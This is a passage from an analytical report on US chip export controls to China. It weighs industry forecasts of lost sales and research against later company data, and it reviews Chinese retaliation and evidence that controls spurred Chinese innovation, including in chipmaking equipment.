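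ITIF illustrates this with an imaginary firm that spends $400,000 on research, design and machinery before it makes anything. Each unit costs $10,000 to make and sells for $14,500. (The article prints $14,450, but its profit figures fit $14,500.) The firm earns $4,500 on each unit, so it has to sell 89 units to recover its initial spending. If it could have sold 100 units and export controls limit it to 75, a profit of $50,000 becomes a loss of $62,500. If it also has to spend 20% of its revenue on new research, it keeps $1,600 per unit and has to sell 250 units to break even.

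This firm is vulnerable because it barely breaks even. If it could have sold 1,000 units, it would have had $14.5 million in revenue and spent $2.9 million of that on research. Losing a quarter of its customers would reduce its research budget to $2.2 million if it kept spending 20% of revenue on research. But it could continue to spend $2.9 million and still make a small profit. A very profitable company does not have to cut research when it loses sales.

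A company that can afford its research might still cut it, because a smaller market makes research less rewarding. Suppose a chip costs $540 million to design and would earn $600 million after manufacturing costs, $100 million of it in China. Without the Chinese customers it would earn only $500 million, so even a company with plenty of cash should drop the project. A chip that would earn $5 billion is worth designing either way. The controls therefore threaten products that were only just worth developing, and outsiders rarely hear about products that a company decided not to design.

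*How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan, 2020), a study for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), calls the link between sales and research a "virtuous circle". American chip companies spent about 17% of their revenue on research in 2018, while companies elsewhere spent between 7% and 14%. The American companies' research gave them better chips, which brought in more customers and higher profit margins, and these paid for more research. The circle can also reverse if a company loses its Chinese customers. It then cuts research, its chips fall behind, and it loses customers in other countries too.

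### ITIF's model of a complete break with China

ITIF's projection that American chip research would fall comes from Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, who estimates what would happen if American companies stopped selling chips to China altogether. The actual controls are far narrower, as Long acknowledges. The model starts with figures for 2024:

Lost sales = world chip sales × China's share of demand × American companies' share of Chinese demand

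American companies' sales in China in 2024 come to about $77 billion ($630.5 billion × 24% × 50.7%). This is the amount they still had to lose. It excludes any sales that BIS had stopped by then, so it does not measure what the controls had already cost them.

Long then divides the $77 billion among foreign competitors. For each type of chip, the model removes American companies from the world market and splits their lost sales among the others in proportion to their market shares. If American companies have 25% of a market, South Korean companies 60% and the rest 15%, the South Korean companies get 80% of the lost sales. Across all types of chip, companies in South Korea gain about $21 billion, the European Union $15 billion, Taiwan $14 billion, Japan $12 billion and China $9 billion. Companies elsewhere gain the remaining $5 billion.

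This division is less reliable than the total. Long assumes that American companies supply 50.7% of every type of chip that China buys, but acknowledges that the true share varies. American companies have only about 25% of the world market for memory chips. If they also supplied 25% of China's memory chips, they would lose about $10 billion from memory instead of $20 billion, and South Korea's gain from memory would halve to about $8 billion. They would lose more than Long estimates in logic chips, where they have 65% of the world market, so the total would fall only to about $73 billion.

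In this model, Chinese customers replace every American chip with one from somewhere else. Long assumes that BIS does not use the foreign direct product rule, which would let it stop many foreign companies from filling the gap. Under these assumptions, a ban is clearly a bad bargain, because it costs American companies $77 billion in sales without reducing China's supply of chips. But BIS does use the rule for advanced chips, and a total ban that included it could cost American companies the same sales while leaving China short of chips.

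Long estimates the effect on research by assuming that American chip companies would keep spending the same share of their revenue on it. In 2024 they spent 17.7%, or $56.2 billion. At that rate, losing $77 billion in sales would cut research spending by about $14 billion, or 24%. Long considers this estimate cautious, arguing that companies usually spend a smaller share of their revenue on research when revenue falls.

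In the model, jobs also fall in proportion to revenue. The industry employed about 345,000 people, or one for every $920,000 of revenue, so the projected drop in revenue would eliminate more than 80,000 jobs. Each of these losses eliminates another 5.7 jobs elsewhere in the economy, including those of restaurant staff who serve the engineers, which adds almost 500,000. Many of these people would presumably find other work, so the figure overstates the lasting loss.

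For later years, Long assumes that American sales to China would have grown by about 1.7% a year, their average rate from 2020 to 2024, while the world market in the model grows by about 5.5%. BIS tightened the controls several times between 2020 and 2024, which may have caused some of the slow growth in sales. With 1.7% growth, the lost sales reach $84 billion after five years and $91 billion after ten. Long also expects Chinese chipmakers in particular to benefit in the long run, but the model cannot show this because it gives them 12% of the lost sales in both the first year and the tenth.

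Long also models milder cases in which American companies lose 50%, 25% or 10% of their Chinese sales, which would cost them $38 billion, $19 billion or $8 billion in the first year. The 10% case is meant to represent controls that apply only to companies on the Entity List. These percentages are assumptions, so we can't use the model to tell which is closest to the controls in force.

ITIF takes money from companies on several sides of the debate over export controls. *Our Supporters* lists Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm, Texas Instruments and the Semiconductor Industry Association among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. It also lists Samsung and TSMC, whose home countries gain sales in Long's model, and Anthropic, whose chief executive opposes selling advanced chips to China. It does not link any donation to a particular study.

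### Earlier forecasts and how one of them turned out

In 2019, while BIS was considering which "emerging technologies" to control, ITIF estimated that too broad a list could cost American firms between $14.1 billion and $56.3 billion in exports over five years. ITIF got this range by assuming that exports from the affected industries would fall by 5%, 10% or 20%. The technologies ranged from biotechnology to robotics, so the estimate is not specific to chips.

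The Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned BCG's 2020 study, though BCG took full responsibility for the analysis. In it, Varas and Varadarajan went into more detail than Long later did, dividing the market into 32 product types and checking whether Chinese customers could buy each one from a company outside the United States. If an established supplier had at least 10% of the world market, they assumed that customers would move 50% to 100% of their American purchases elsewhere. If American companies had more than 90% of the market, they assumed that nobody would switch. They found established alternatives for 73% of what China bought.

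On these assumptions, American companies would lose more than half of their Chinese business even if Washington kept the Entity List as it stood in early 2020. Their worldwide revenue would fall by 16%, or $36 billion at the 2018 level. The list itself would block only $8 billion of these sales. Another $19 billion would be lost because Chinese companies not on the list would switch suppliers as a precaution. Cuts in research would make American chips less competitive and cost a further $8 billion.

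BCG estimated that a complete ban would cost firms $83 billion in sales, including $25 billion lost later because they had cut research. Long leaves out this later loss, which helps to explain why Long's estimate for a complete ban is lower than BCG's, even though the world chip market had grown by a third between the two estimates.

*Understanding US-China Decoupling*, a study by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021), a business lobby, and the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that a complete break would cost the chip industry $54 billion to $124 billion in output and $12 billion in research. A fact sheet for the same project, *Costs of U.S.-China Economic Decoupling*, attributes the $124 billion and the $12 billion to BCG, along with an $83 billion loss of revenue, so those figures are not independent of BCG's work.

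Other publications then repeated these numbers. Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) credits the $83 billion to the Chamber in China, and Long cites BCG's research estimate as support for ITIF's. The $83 billion appears in three publications but comes from a single forecast. Rhodium itself considered a precise answer beyond the capacity of economics, and it did not try to put a monetary value on the costs or benefits to American security.

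| Forecast | Who paid or published | Assumed restriction | Lost sales | Lost research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 2019 | ITIF | Exports of emerging technologies fall by 5% to 20% | $14 billion to $56 billion over five years | No estimate |
| Varas and Varadarajan, 2020 | Semiconductor Industry Association | Entity List stays as it was in early 2020 | $36 billion a year | $5 billion to $10 billion a year |
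| Varas and Varadarajan, 2020 | Semiconductor Industry Association | No chip sales to China | $83 billion a year | At least $12 billion a year |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2021 | The Chamber, with Rhodium | No chip sales to China | $83 billion a year (BCG's figure) | At least $12 billion a year (BCG's figure) |
| Long, 2025 | ITIF | No chip sales to China | $77 billion in the first year | $14 billion in the first year |

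BCG's forecast for the Entity List is the easiest to check, because BIS kept those restrictions and added much stricter ones. BCG expected most of the damage to appear within two or three years. It projected that American companies' share of the world chip market would fall from 48% to 40%, and their annual research spending from $40 billion to between $30 billion and $35 billion. According to the industry figures that Long uses, their share in 2024 was 50.4% and they spent $56.2 billion on research.

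World figures alone are not enough to disprove BCG's forecast of the restrictions' effect, because the American share might have reached 58% without them. But BCG also predicted that American companies would lose more than half of their business in China, where they still supplied 50.7% of demand in 2024. The restrictions cannot have cut that share by more than half, because it would then have been above 100% without them.

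This argument has two weaknesses. China might have bought more chips if the United States had not restricted them, and BCG counted only purchases by Chinese device makers, whereas the 2024 figure may use a broader definition. Even so, it is hard to think of a plausible scenario without controls in which BCG's forecast would have been right. BCG's most likely mistake was the $19 billion it attributed to precautionary switching. Chinese companies that could still buy American chips seem to have kept buying far more of them than BCG expected. Its forecast for a complete ban remains untested.

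### What thirty companies spent

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined the research budgets, patents and investor calls of 30 large American and allied chip companies since 2017. The companies were those in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index in September 2024. The author, Andreas Schumacher, used managers' statements to investors to identify which companies the 2019 Huawei listing had affected and which the October 2022 rules had affected. Two companies were in both groups. He compared both groups with the companies that neither measure had affected.

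In the two years after the Huawei listing, affected and unaffected companies both spent about 30% more on research than in the two years before. Patent filings rose by 21% at the affected companies and by 12% at the others. After the October 2022 rules, the affected companies increased research spending by 68% and the others by 27%. Schumacher could not compare patents for this period because applications become public only 18 months after filing. He found no call in which managers said the controls had reduced innovation, and concluded there was no substantial evidence of harm.

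The difference of 41 percentage points in the 2022 comparison of research spending is far more likely to come from growth in the AI market than from the loss of Chinese customers. As Schumacher himself suggests, the affected companies were the ones selling chips and machines for AI data centers, and this market was growing much faster than the rest of the industry. If their research spending would have risen by 80% without the controls, and the controls reduced that increase by 12 percentage points, he would still have observed an increase of 68%. Governments were also promising subsidies to chip companies at the time, including through the CHIPS Act, which may have encouraged them to spend more.

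The comparison for 2019 is more informative because it largely predates the AI boom. Research spending grew equally fast in both groups, so the Huawei listing probably did not cause large cuts, though the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. The New York Fed study found that suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% relative to similar firms after BIS listed their customers. The same proportional drop in research spending would have reduced its growth from 30% to 19%. With only 30 companies in three groups, ordinary differences between their budgets could hide a gap of that size.

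The choice of companies also favours a reassuring result, because it leaves out any company that had lost enough business by 2024 to drop out of the index. Managers also have reason to sound confident when they talk to investors, just as their trade association has reason to sound worried when it writes to BIS. But managers risk lawsuits if they mislead investors about a serious problem, so the fact that none of them mentioned one is fairly good evidence that the controls had not forced these companies into sharp cuts.

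### What the AI boom may be hiding

Nvidia, the company most closely associated with the chip controls, spent $7.05 billion on research in the quarter that ended in July 2026, 64% more than a year earlier (Nvidia, 2026). At that rate it would spend $28 billion a year, about 70% of what the American chip industry spent in 2018. Its forecast for the next quarter included no Chinese revenue from data center processors.

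Nvidia also paid its shareholders about $26 billion that quarter, nearly four times its research budget. It paid them another $28.1 billion the following quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). A company that pays out this much can make up for several billion dollars of lost Chinese profit by cutting share repurchases instead of research. Shareholders can therefore lose heavily, as with the $130 billion in the New York Fed study, without any slowdown in technology.

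Nvidia's accounts also raise doubts about ITIF's fixed proportion. Between the July quarters of 2025 and 2026, revenue rose by $49.5 billion and research spending by $2.8 billion. That is less than 6 cents of research for each additional dollar of revenue, compared with 17.7 cents in Long's model. Research budgets take time to catch up with such rapid growth, and a company may not cut research at the same rate when revenue falls. But it seems unlikely that Nvidia would cut research by 17.7 cents for each dollar of sales lost in China.

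Other companies, such as makers of simpler chips for cars or phones, may have lost Chinese customers without gaining any from the AI boom. Schumacher gave each company equal weight so that the largest would not dominate his averages, but growth at some companies in a group could still offset cuts at others.

American chip companies have more revenue, bigger research budgets and a larger share of the world market than they did in 2018, so defenders of the controls can reasonably say that the downward spiral critics in the industry predicted did not happen. The most profitable companies have paid for research out of profits that the controls barely reduced.

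The industry's best argument is that an exceptional boom in AI spending has covered the loss. Companies base development decisions partly on sales they expect many years ahead, and when AI spending slows, they may miss the Chinese customers who have gone elsewhere. For example, the Stimson Center expected Qualcomm to lose sales of 60 million chipsets in 2024 after Huawei replaced Qualcomm's processors in one of its phones. CSIS accepts that the long-term effects are unknown and warns governments not to read its results as permission to expand controls indiscriminately.

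A rough calculation shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose the controls cost American chip companies $19 billion a year in sales, as in Long's 25% case. If the companies cut research by 17.7 cents for each dollar of lost sales, they would spend $3.4 billion less on it, or 6% of the industry's 2024 total. At Nvidia's rate of less than 6 cents, they would spend about $1.1 billion less, or 2%. If progress is proportional to spending, the larger cut would set them back about three weeks for each year of controls, and the smaller cut about one week.

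Over five years, the delay adds up to between one and three and a half months. These are probably overestimates, since companies tend to cut their least promising projects first, and a delay in chips may not delay AI by as much. But even a one-month delay matters for a control that needs to add only three months to the American lead to justify its cost.

### Chinese retaliation

The Chinese government has also taken customers away from American companies. In May 2023 it announced that Micron, an American memory chipmaker, had failed a security review, and barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying its products. In July it introduced export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. In August Intel gave up its $5.4 billion purchase of Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli contract chipmaker, after Chinese regulators did not approve it. CSIS's *Balancing the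 Ledger* treats these steps as part of China's response to American restrictions.

The cost of each of these steps is unclear. Micron lost sales at once and, according to Long, later decided to stop supplying server chips to China. But South Korean competitors that took over its Chinese customers may have had fewer chips to sell elsewhere, which would have let Micron make up some of the lost sales in other markets. Intel lost the $353 million fee it paid Tower for ending the deal, plus however much more Tower would have been worth to it than the $5.4 billion purchase price, which it never paid. A licence requirement for gallium may do little more than delay buyers' shipments if Chinese officials approve the exports.

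China went further in December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States a day after BIS announced new chip rules. The US Geological Survey had estimated the previous month that a complete Chinese ban on both metals could reduce American output by about $3.4 billion. This is small compared with the forecast losses in chip sales, but an estimate based on chip exporters' accounts would miss it because it would fall on different companies, including makers of radar and fibre-optic equipment that sell nothing to China.

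It is unclear how much of this the chip controls caused. The timing of the December ban makes a connection hard to deny. The connection is more doubtful for Micron because China had been trying to replace American chips for years. According to the Chamber's fact sheet, a 2014 Chinese plan already aimed to meet at least 70% of domestic demand by 2025, and officials used procurement rules against foreign suppliers. Micron might have lost its customers later anyway, in which case the controls cost it the sales it would have made in the meantime.

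China also seems to choose targets whose products it can do without. When it imposed tariffs on more than half of its American imports in 2018 and 2019, it left out chips and the machines that make them, which its factories needed. Micron was an easier target because Chinese customers could buy memory chips from South Korean and domestic companies. The availability of other suppliers may therefore have influenced which companies China hurt, even if American controls influenced when it retaliated.

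China's restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic products, show why it is hard to separate the effects of the chip controls from those of other disputes. China began requiring licences to export seven of these metals in April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, so it would be wrong to attribute that measure to the chip controls. In October China extended its rules on rare earths, ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China's move in October looks much more like a response to export controls, though not to those on chips in particular.

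Washington and Beijing then agreed to suspend China's extended rules and the BIS ownership rule for a year. The threat to rare earth supplies thus helped remove an American restriction, at least temporarily. Such retaliation raises the cost of the controls and can also make them less effective, because BIS cannot use a suspended rule to deny goods to a company.

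## How Chinese firms responded: the 2007 rule and the equipment industry

American controls may also have led Chinese companies to develop the goods they could no longer buy. The most careful evidence for this comes from a 2007 BIS rule, issued long before the chip controls. Evidence from the chipmaking equipment industry is more recent but harder to interpret, because China had planned to replace foreign machines anyway.

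### The products that BIS dropped from its list

In July 2006 BIS proposed a rule to keep American goods with both civilian and military uses away from the Chinese military. It issued the final version, known as the China Military Catch-All Rule, in June 2007. Exporters needed a licence for the listed goods if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put them to a military use. They could still sell to civilian buyers, but many exporters could not work out which Chinese companies had military ties and stopped selling to avoid the risk, so some of the trade was lost to over-compliance.

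The draft covered 77 product groups in the international customs classification. After public comments and a review by several agencies, BIS dropped 18, including gear-cutting machines, electrical meters and some instruments for inspecting silicon wafers. It controlled the other 59, which included jet engines, lathes, computers, optical fibre and lasers.

Liu and colleagues used the dropped products to estimate what would have happened without the rule. They followed about 10,000 Chinese firms between 2000 and 2013 through customs, tax and patent records. They counted a firm as affected if it had imported any of the controlled products before 2007. The comparison firms had imported some of the dropped products but none of the controlled ones. They compared the two groups using difference-in-differences, adjusting for local conditions and each firm's earlier growth and research.

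This comparison is more convincing than one between importers of jet engines and Chinese firms in general, because officials originally wanted to control both sets of products. The two groups' research and patenting also followed similar paths before 2007, as the method requires.

### Fewer imports and more patents

The table shows how affected firms changed relative to the comparison firms. The last row does the same for domestic companies that supplied them.

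| Outcome | Firms with any, before 2007 | Change in that share | Change in amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the United States | 27% | −18.2 points | −89.5% |
| Controlled goods imported from anywhere | 53% | −10.1 points | −55.4% |
| Research spending | 32% | +3.6 points | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | 12% | +2.8 points | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | 2% | +1.1 points | +65.1% |
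| Domestic suppliers' applications related to controlled goods | 2% | +4.4 points | +361% |

Total imports of the controlled goods fell, so firms did not simply buy the same goods from Europe or Japan. They began doing more research within two years, and their patenting was still higher six years later. Much of this patenting was unrelated to the controlled goods, which suggests that firms changed their products or methods as well as looking for substitutes. Private firms accounted for the increase, although the sample included too few state-owned firms to say much about them. The affected firms' sales fell by about 3% and their capital by about 6% relative to the comparison firms.

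The percentage increases look more dramatic than the underlying numbers. By the study's method of calculation, the average affected firm went from about 0.24 patent applications a year to 0.34, or one extra application every ten years. The 49% rise in research spending depends on the unit of measurement. Most firms reported no research, so the study used a transformation that can handle zeros. The smaller the unit, the more weight this transformation gives to firms that start doing research. The accounts appear to be in thousands of yuan, and in single yuan the same data would show a rise of roughly 90%. The changes in the share of firms do not depend on the unit.

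Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis in two other ways. When they paired each affected firm with a comparison firm of similar size, growth and research record, patenting still rose, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. The second method gave more weight to comparison firms with a similar history, but they could apply it to only about a third of the data. With this method, fewer firms imported controlled goods, but the fall in the total value of those imports was not significant. Patents related to the controlled goods rose under every method. Copying is unlikely to explain the result, because patents that Chinese examiners later granted rose too, and Chinese law has required inventions to be new worldwide since 2008.

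The finding about suppliers is weaker than it looks because the tax invoices that show who supplied whom begin only in 2014, seven years after the rule. Companies that succeeded in developing a controlled product after 2007 were more likely to be selling it in 2014, and so to appear in the data as suppliers, while those that tried and failed might be missing. Total patents and research spending did not rise significantly among the suppliers, so the suppliers may have moved engineers from other projects instead of doing more research.

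In deciding to drop the 18 product groups, BIS gave most weight to military usefulness, followed by how much of a product the United States exported and whether other countries sold it. The Chinese government may have had similar priorities. Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published by CSIS, points to a Chinese science plan of 2006 that called for self-sufficiency in chip technology and started large state projects. If such projects favoured goods with military uses, patents related to the controlled goods would have risen faster even without the American rule. The strong response from private firms counts against this explanation, but private firms can also receive state money.

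### An effect that can change sign

Even with these doubts, the study shows that a control can keep goods out of a country and increase that country's research at the same time. The control's effectiveness may then depend on when it is measured. Suppose that one year after a control begins, Chinese firms are 12 months behind where they would have been without it, and that their extra research then recovers four months each year. They would be eight months behind after two years, level after four, and eight months ahead after six. The average effect over the first seven years would be zero.

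This control would suit an official who needs a lead for the next two years, but not one planning for the next decade. Chinese firms might also never catch up fully if the easiest substitutes come first, or if they lack parts that only foreign companies make. The study cannot distinguish these cases because it counted patents without measuring how well Chinese products performed, and a firm can patent a new lathe that is worse than the American one it used to import.

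*How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026) presents the research as a warning that controls may backfire. The warning is reasonable, but the title overstates the evidence, which concerns one rule and the firms it affected. Wen and the other researchers left open whether the extra patents made Chinese firms more productive and whether the harm from those patents outweighs the benefits of controls.

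The result is even harder to apply to advanced chips. The 2007 list included some complex products, such as jet engines, but also ball bearings and nylon fibres. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips, has more than 100,000 parts and fires a laser at droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's (2025) testimony to Congress. McGuire helped to design American controls while in government, so he has reason to defend them, but few people would dispute that such a machine is harder to replace than a lathe. The rules of October 2022 also stopped Americans from supplying parts and advice to Chinese equipment makers, which made it harder for those firms to replace restricted imports.

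A study of more recent controls found the opposite effect on patents. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), compared 182 Chinese firms on the Entity List with similar unlisted firms. Listing reduced the number of patents firms applied for and how often those patents were later cited. The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors, and those firms worked less with Americans after listing. This loss of collaboration may explain why the studies differ, since the 2007 rule had mainly cut off goods.

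Other studies also contradict that result. Albertson and colleagues cite four that found more research or patenting after firms were listed. The World Bank paper's results match the 2007 study's on one point. Patenting rose modestly in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones, much as it had among suppliers after 2007. The chip industry's most important suppliers are the companies that make chipmaking machines.

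### Plans that predate the controls

Chip factories need machines that print patterns on silicon, carve material away, deposit thin layers and inspect the result. According to McGuire, five companies hold 80% to 85% of the world market for these machines: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. In 2023 Chinese companies had about 3%.

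China had set out to change this well before the chip controls. A government roadmap from September 2015, quoted in Allen's late-2024 CSIS study, set targets for Chinese suppliers to provide half of the equipment for chips of 90 to 32 nanometers by 2020, and 30% for more advanced chips of 20 to 14 nanometers by 2025. China was also to make its own EUV machines before 2030. Naura, China's largest equipment maker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the countrywide rules.

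Allen accepts that American policy made China more determined. In April 2018 the United States cut off sales of American chips to ZTE, and Chinese leaders treated this as a turning point. The next year, Yangtze Memory (YMTC), a maker of memory chips, and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to work full time on removing American technology from its production. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it was preparing for controls it expected.

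The YMTC case can support either side, depending on the baseline. YMTC would have made this effort without the October 2022 rules, because it had already begun, but it might not have if the United States had left ZTE and Huawei alone. Allen thinks the controls increased the desire for domestic machines but doubts that they necessarily led to faster progress in making them.

He supports this with the research budgets of the eight largest listed Chinese equipment makers, which had grown very fast since 2015. Their growth slowed somewhat after 2021, though it would be expected to speed up if the controls had simply caused a boom. Allen suggests that the 2022 and 2023 rules cut these companies off from foreign parts and expertise. Chinese chipmakers may also have spent their money on foreign machines while they could still get them, leaving less for domestic ones. This second explanation would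 make the slowdown temporary, and it fits later sales figures fairly well. The data leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which publish no accounts and may be doing some of the most ambitious work.

### American machines sold in China

American equipment sales in China rose for years, although they should have fallen if Chinese companies had quickly replaced American machines. According to CSIS, the three American companies' combined revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure was an estimate). Allen thinks the most likely reason is that Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling before the next round of controls. Executives at ASML and Lam described something similar in 2024, and some of the machines were probably still waiting to be installed. Stockpiling brings forward some sales from later years, so the controls look cheap at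 first and expensive afterwards.

The companies also supplied more of their China sales from outside the United States. In 2016 their equipment sales to China were 1.1 times the value of such equipment exported there from the United States. By 2024 they were 3.1 times that value. Early versions of the controls covered only goods that left the United States, and in 2020 KLA's chief executive told investors that the rules would affect tools made in California, but the company also had plants in Israel and Singapore. The United States lost factory work in this way without keeping those machines from China. The trade study by Bonnet and colleagues found that other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66%, but part of that increase may have come from American companies' factories in Asia.

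American revenue in China finally fell behind in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*.

| Company | China's share of revenue, fiscal 2024 | China's share, fiscal 2025 | Revenue from China, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | 37% | 30% | $8.5 billion |
| Lam Research | 42% | 34% | $6.2 billion |
| KLA | 43% | 33% | $4.0 billion |

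Applied's finance chief estimated that American restrictions had closed off about 10% of the Chinese market in fiscal 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. If the figure for 2025 was 20%, and Applied would have sold as well in the closed part of the market as in the rest, it lost about $2.1 billion in sales that year. This estimate leaves out sales lost to customers who could still buy American machines but chose not to.

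In November 2025, Applied Materials forecast that Chinese spending would fall in 2026 because of the controls (Teleborsa, *Applied Materials, ricavi record nel 2025 ma allarme Cina*, 2025). A year later, its quarterly sales in China were about 35% higher, at $2.64 billion. Sales elsewhere had grown faster, so China's share of its revenue fell from 29% to 25% (The Straits Times, *Applied Materials forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates on strong AI chip demand*, 2026).

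Lam's sales have been less steady. China provided 26% of its revenue in the quarter that ended in June 2026, or about $1.7 billion, and 35% in the next quarter, or about $2.9 billion (Lam Research, 2026). Asianet Newsable's *LRCX Stock Tumbles Overnight Despite Record Profits* reported that Lam expected the share to fall substantially by December as Chinese-owned customers bought less. Foreign companies with factories in China were still buying. Their purchases also count as Chinese revenue, so sales in China overstate how much equipment Chinese chipmakers are getting.

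Some lost Chinese sales cost the equipment makers little. ASML's finance chief told analysts in 2024 that the company bases its forecasts on world demand for silicon wafers, and that it doesn't matter to ASML which country makes them. If a control means that a factory opens in Taiwan instead of China, Applied Materials can sell its machines in Taiwan. But if a factory in China replaces Applied's machines with Naura's, Applied loses the sale. The long-term cost to American equipment makers therefore depends mostly on how much the controls helped their Chinese rivals.

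### The growth of Chinese equipment makers

Those rivals have grown quickly. Naura had revenue of 27.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, more than four times its revenue for all of 2020. AMEC, which specialises in etching machines, grew by 37% in 2025. Three Chinese companies were among the world's 20 largest equipment makers that year, up from one in 2022, and Naura rose from eighth place to fifth, according to ECNS's *China narrows semiconductor equipment gap* (2026). But the Chinese companies' profit margins shrank because they were undercutting one another for orders that used to go to foreign suppliers.

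Estimates of Chinese equipment makers' share of their home market are less reliable. Allen put it at 9.6% of spending in 2023 and cited another estimate of 15%. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, gives 25% for 2024 and 35% for 2025. A Russian report, CNews' *Китай резко ускорил импортозамещение «железа» для выпуска чипов* (2026), attributes the 2024 and 2025 figures to China's semiconductor industry association and describes them as a share of machines, not of spending. Part of the apparent jump after 2023 may therefore reflect a change of definition.

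Shivakumar and his co-authors say the 35% beat the Made in China 2025 programme's 30% target. But in the roadmap that Allen quotes, that target applied to equipment for chips of 20 to 14 nanometers. Most of the recent gains seem to be in equipment for older chips, so the industry may have missed the original target by a wide margin.

Progress also varies by type of machine. For older generations of chips, Chinese companies supply roughly half or more of the etching machines and over 80% of those that strip away used coatings, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs* (2026). Their share of lithography machines is below 5%, though CNews gives 18%, another sign that these numbers are rough. China still depends on foreign companies for the machines that are hardest to make, and the controls do not cover all of those machines. The American Enterprise Institute's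 *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers cannot get EUV lithography machines but are still acquiring and adapting the older generation.

### Solar panels and electric cars

Those who think controls are futile and those who think they are necessary both cite other Chinese industries. The United States placed no export controls on equipment for making solar cells, and China came to dominate both the cells and the equipment. Tesla began a major expansion in China in 2018 and worked closely with local suppliers, who now also supply its Chinese competitors. In both industries China became a strong competitor while it could buy what it wanted, so open sales do not reliably keep a country dependent on foreign suppliers.

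Allen warns against the further conclusion that export controls would have stopped China in these industries. Solar equipment is similar to some chipmaking equipment but much simpler, and he thinks such differences in difficulty predict progress better than the presence or absence of controls. He cites a September 2024 analysis in which China was on course to beat its targets for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for equipment and materials.

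That comparison has a weakness, because the United States tends to control what China finds hardest to make. Slow progress in those areas could mean that the controls work, that the technology is difficult, or both. To separate these explanations, an analyst would need to compare machines that are equally hard to make, only some of which were controlled. Liu and colleagues could make a similar comparison because BIS dropped some similar products from its list.

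### Would China have done it anyway?

Allen and the localization paper agree that China wanted its own equipment industry before the controls, but disagree about how much its plans would have achieved without them. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell argue that the government pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy domestic products, with disappointing results because foreign ones were better. In their view, the controls gave customers a reason to switch that subsidies had not, since a factory full of American machines might lose its supply of spare parts.

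This is the most convincing argument that the controls sped China up, because equipment makers need customers in order to improve their machines. Qualifying a new tool for an advanced production line takes 18 to 24 months, and a chipmaker that tries one risks ruining valuable wafers. In May 2026 the founder of SMIC and the head of AMEC went on Chinese television together to ask chipmakers to give domestic machines more trials. AMEC's head complained that customers still chose foreign tools out of habit. Chipmakers that were still reluctant after more than three years of countrywide controls would probably have been even more reluctant without them.

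Evidence beyond China's old plans also supports the view that its equipment industry would have grown anyway. Han, Jiang and Mei find that China's dependence on American technology peaked around 2009 and has declined since. Open trade also helped Chinese competitors directly, because before October 2022 foreign companies could sell parts and advice to Chinese equipment makers and help Chinese chipmakers develop advanced production methods. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that sales before 2018 earned American firms revenue but let China build some competitive capabilities. A baseline without controls should therefore include less demand for Chinese machines but more foreign help in making them.

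The estimated cost and effect of the controls both depend on the baseline. Suppose Chinese chipmakers spend $40 billion a year on equipment and 35% of it goes to domestic suppliers. If that share would have been 20% without the controls, foreign companies lose $6 billion in sales a year and Chinese equipment makers gain the same amount, some of which pays for research. If it would have been 33%, the loss and the gain are each only $0.8 billion.

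Allen concludes that no change in American policy would persuade China to give up, and that partial controls bring nearly all the costs of strict ones with few of the benefits. The first claim is plausible, but the second is hard to reconcile with the $19 billion that the three American companies earned in China in fiscal 2025, most of which a complete ban would have put at risk. The second claim would hold only if Chinese customers were about to abandon American machines anyway.

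One way that could help settle the dispute is to look at which foreign machines Chinese companies replace. A plan for self-sufficiency gives them reason to replace Dutch and Japanese machines as well as American ones, whereas fear of American controls should hurt American suppliers most. Allen heard from people in the industry that Chinese customers were asking suppliers to ship from outside the United States and to remove American citizens from their supply chains. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* also argues that broad American controls "turbocharged" efforts to do without American tools. These reports suggest that the controls changed which companies lost sales in China, even if foreign companies as a group would have lost many of those sales anyway.

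Purchasing records from individual factories would be more informative. Chinese plants that make older chips can still buy most foreign machines, while American companies cannot supply the advanced plants at all. If both kinds of plant had bought the same types of machine at the same rate before 2022, a faster switch to domestic machines by the advanced plants would show the direct effect of the controls. But the comparison would miss the effect on plants that can still buy foreign machines and may switch because they fear being restricted next, as YMTC did. To measure that effect, analysts would also need to know when each plant began testing domestic machines and whether officials had told it to, because Beijing's informal target of 50% domestic equipment in new factories could produce the same pattern.

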